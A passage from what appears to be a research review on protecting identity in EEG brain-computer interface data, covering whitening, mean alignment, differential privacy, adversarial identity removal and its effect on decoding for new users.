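| | 0.80 | 13.2% | 53.2% |

Whitening shows the usual trade-off between privacy and decoding accuracy. Muhaimin and Nagarajan describe it as roughly one point of accuracy lost per point of privacy gained, but that ratio holds only at low whitening strengths. Raising the strength from 0.20 to 0.35 lowers the attacker's accuracy by 4.6 points and the decoder's by 4.0, while raising it from 0.35 to 0.70 lowers the attacker's by 2.8 points and the decoder's by 9.7. A strength of 0.55 is better than 0.80 because it has the same leakage and decodes seven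 points more accurately. The trade-off was much more favorable on OpenBMI, where raising the strength from 0.20 to 0.80 cut the attacker's accuracy from 37.5% to 7.5% and reduced decoding accuracy by less than three points.

Increasing the strength of mean alignment to about 0.9 improves both privacy and task accuracy on both datasets. A user has no reason to stop earlier, so only the choice of whitening strength requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

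Used alone, mean alignment lowers decoding accuracy by about one point compared with unprotected EEG. It raised accuracy from 51.2% to 64.9% in an experiment that used whitening throughout, but most of that gain recovers accuracy lost to whitening when people's averages differ.

Reducing covariance leakage to chance greatly lowers decoding accuracy. Muhaimin and Nagarajan tried 256 combinations of settings on BCI IV 2a. The most private combination held the best attacker to 11.3% accuracy, but decoding accuracy fell to 45.2%, which kept only 43% of the original advantage over chance.

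A developer also has to choose settings before seeing the data they will be applied to. Muhaimin and Nagarajan chose theirs on the first session of BCI IV 2a, allowing decoding accuracy to drop by at most half a point. On the second session, the same settings lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. The drop measured on the day of calibration can therefore be much smaller than the drop in later use, even though these settings turned out to be close to the best available at that level of accuracy.

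### Differential privacy

All the methods in the table rely on experiments to show that they protect people. Differential privacy offers a proof instead. A randomised release is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set A of possible outputs,

P(output in A | D) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(output in A | D′).

With a small ε, the output looks almost the same whichever record went in, so no attacker can learn much about that record. Swapping one record for another changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.7 at ε = 1, and at most about 22,000 at ε = 10. The usual way to guarantee this limit is to add noise in proportion to Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest change that swapping one record could cause in the output before noise is added.

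Muhaimin and Nagarajan added Laplace noise to covariance matrices from BCI IV 2a. Each record was a single trial, and its matrix was scaled so that the channel powers added up to one. With 22 channels, the worst-case change Δ is 44, while a typical power is about 1/22. The noise was therefore nearly 1,000 times as large as a typical power at ε = 1, and still about 100 times as large at ε = 10.

Under differential privacy, decoding accuracy fell to between 29% and 36%, compared with 64.9% under the Riemannian transform and 25% by chance. The best attacker identified the person in 22% to 34% of trials, compared with 15.6% under the transform. Raising ε from 1 to 10 made no clear difference. On the common scale, differential privacy left 13% to 29% of the identity leakage and kept 14% to 23% of the advantage of the decoder used for the other rows. Using the crude rule to send one trial in five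 unaltered and withhold the rest would give about the same result.

With Laplace noise added to each trial at ε = 1, the best attacker named the right person out of nine 28.7% of the time over 2,592 trials. If each trial satisfied the guarantee, an attacker who sees one noisy matrix could be right at most e/(e + 8), or 25.4%, of the time. The difference is larger than sampling error would explain. The protected trials probably contained something that the noise did not cover, such as the shape of the waveform over time, which some of the attackers and decoders need.

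This experiment tests one formulation, in which the device publishes a noisy covariance matrix for every trial and the noise has to hide any possible replacement of that matrix. This makes the task hard to preserve, because 22 channels give 253 separate numbers to protect in each trial. It also protects identity only weakly. The guarantee covers one trial, and each person contributed 288 trials per session, so the formal limit for a whole session is 288ε, which rules out almost nothing. Muhaimin and Nagarajan did not test adding noise to a short learned representation or to statistics averaged over many people, which would need a smaller Δ and could give a very different result.

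### People who were not in the training data

REAN and the Riemannian transform kept their task performance on people who had also supplied training data, but a product has to work for new people. Removing identity could plausibly help with this, since a decoder that has learned patterns specific to 40 people's brains may perform worse on someone else's.

Ozdenizci, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations from EEG via Adversarial Inference*, tested this with 48 people who imagined moving the left or right hand, 100 times each. They trained on 40 people and tested on the other eight without calibration, rotated the groups until everyone had been in the test group, and repeated the procedure ten times with different groupings. They trained the encoder against an adversary that predicted which of the 40 training people a trial came from. They did this with three standard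 EEG networks of very different sizes.

With λ = 0, the adversary identified the person in 48.5% of validation trials for EEGNet, 31.4% for DeepConvNet and 62.6% for ShallowConvNet, where chance is 2.5%. The researchers trained each network at a series of λ values up to 0.1 or 0.2. Leakage fell as λ rose, but at high values the networks also became worse at telling left from right. The researchers chose λ by much the same rule as in their study of recording days, stopping before task accuracy on the validation trials dropped.

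| Network | Encoder parameters | Identity at λ = 0 | Chosen λ | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 1,872 | 48.5% | 0.03 | No significant change (*p* = 0.59) |
| DeepConvNet | 172,150 | 31.4% | 0.05 | Significant gain (*p* = 0.003) |
| ShallowConvNet | 103,040 | 62.6% | 0.05 | Significant gain (*p* = 0.02) |

Accuracy rose by more than four points for some people and by 14 for one, but Ozdenizci and colleagues call the lack of a consistently large increase a concern. The amount of leakage did not predict the benefit, since DeepConvNet leaked the least and had the clearest improvement. Network size may matter more, because a network with 1,872 parameters has little capacity to memorise people. All ten repetitions used the same 48 people, so the *p*-values may be somewhat too small.

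Maps of which electrodes influenced each decision suggest why removal can help the task. In several trials, the ordinary networks relied on eye blinks, jaw muscles or electrodes at the back of the head, while the adversarially trained ones relied more on the brain areas that control movement. One participant's blinks were enough for the ordinary DeepConvNet to recognise that person with 88% confidence. The researchers picked these trials as illustrations, so the trials show that this can happen, but not how often.

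The validation trials used to choose λ came from the 40 training people. Identifying the person can improve a network's performance on those trials, so a curve drawn from them overstates how much removal reduces task performance for everyone else. To set λ for future customers, a developer should draw the curve from people held out of training.

The study also measured leakage only on the 40 training people, so its results don't show whether an encoder that hides their identities also hides those of the eight newcomers. To test this, a researcher would have to train an attacker on labelled, protected recordings of the newcomers and test it on their later recordings. REAN's researchers likewise leave use on unseen people to future work.

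#### A wider look at the evidence

According to the survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, why a model fails on new people depends on how labels relate to individuals. If each person has one fixed label, as in diagnosis, the model can learn to recognise the training patients rather than the condition, and accuracy above 95% has dropped to about 60% on new patients. In tasks such as motor imagery, where each person passes through every state, the difficulty is that the same state produces different EEG signals in different people.

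Adversarial training is one of many responses to this, and some of the others strengthen identity information instead of removing it. CLOCS, COMET and LEAD, three systems for medical signals, are trained to place recordings of the same person close together and recordings of different people far apart. Their developers found that this helps on new patients. The survey calls this an apparent paradox and suggests that a classifier can ignore identity more easily when the encoder has separated it clearly. This is bad for privacy, because a developer who cares only about accuracy may have good reason to make embeddings more identifying.

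The survey does not rank these approaches or estimate an average gain. Studies filter the EEG differently, exclude different participants and split the data differently, and these choices can change accuracy by as much as the gains reported for new methods. The survey cites the 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge, with more than 3,000 participants and one shared evaluation, as a better basis for comparison. The evidence supports the claim that moderate removal of identity often reduces decoding accuracy for new people only slightly, but not the general claim that removal improves it.

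### When removing identity helps and when it hurts

A small example separates the two cases. Suppose one EEG feature distinguishes imagined left and right movements, and the two movements are equally common.

| Person | Left | Right | Left, minus own average | Right, minus own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

For A and B, no single threshold on the original feature is right more than 75% of the time. Subtracting each person's average makes the decoder right every time and hides which of the two is wearing the headset. Removing identity helps the task here because the difference between their averages was causing the decoder's errors. Euclidean alignment on BCI IV 2a is an example with real data.

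C's brain responds in the opposite way to A's. After subtraction, A and C produce +1 and −1 equally often, so the feature doesn't reveal who is wearing the headset. It also doesn't reveal which movement the wearer is imagining, unless the recipient knows who the wearer is. Without the wearer's identity, the decoder performs at chance, even though identity is unrelated to which movement someone imagines.

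The loss is avoidable if the personal adjustment happens before the release. In a short calibration session, the headset could detect that C's signal is reversed, flip it, and send a number that means the same thing for everyone. The service would then decode perfectly without learning who the wearer is. Accuracy suffers when personal information is deleted before it has been used for this adjustment. The survey finds that tuning a decoder with even a small amount of labelled data from the new person clearly beats using it unadjusted. If the service does that tuning on its own servers, it needs to know which recordings come from the same person, and full removal of identity would prevent this.

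Wu and colleagues note that cuffless wearables need calibration for each user to estimate blood pressure, because the offset between people is the hard part. Their method trains a network on pulse recordings (PPG) to follow changes within a person. With their second PPG encoder, it lowered the error in systolic pressure from 8.21 to 7.83 mmHg and in heart rate from 2.67 to 2.38 beats per minute. They computed these errors after subtracting each person's average, so they measure how well the network tracks changes but leave out the person's usual level, which a cuff reading would have to supply.

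Encoding more identity information did not improve heart-rate tracking. When Wu and colleagues trained their first encoder to distinguish windows drawn from many recordings, it identified the right person among 75 in 21.8% of cases, up from 8.9% with the usual training, but its heart-rate error rose slightly, from 2.50 to 2.62. At a second hospital, their own method reduced the heart-rate error from 2.49 to 2.02 with the same encoder. For blood pressure at that hospital, every version did worse than predicting that a patient's pressure stays at its average.
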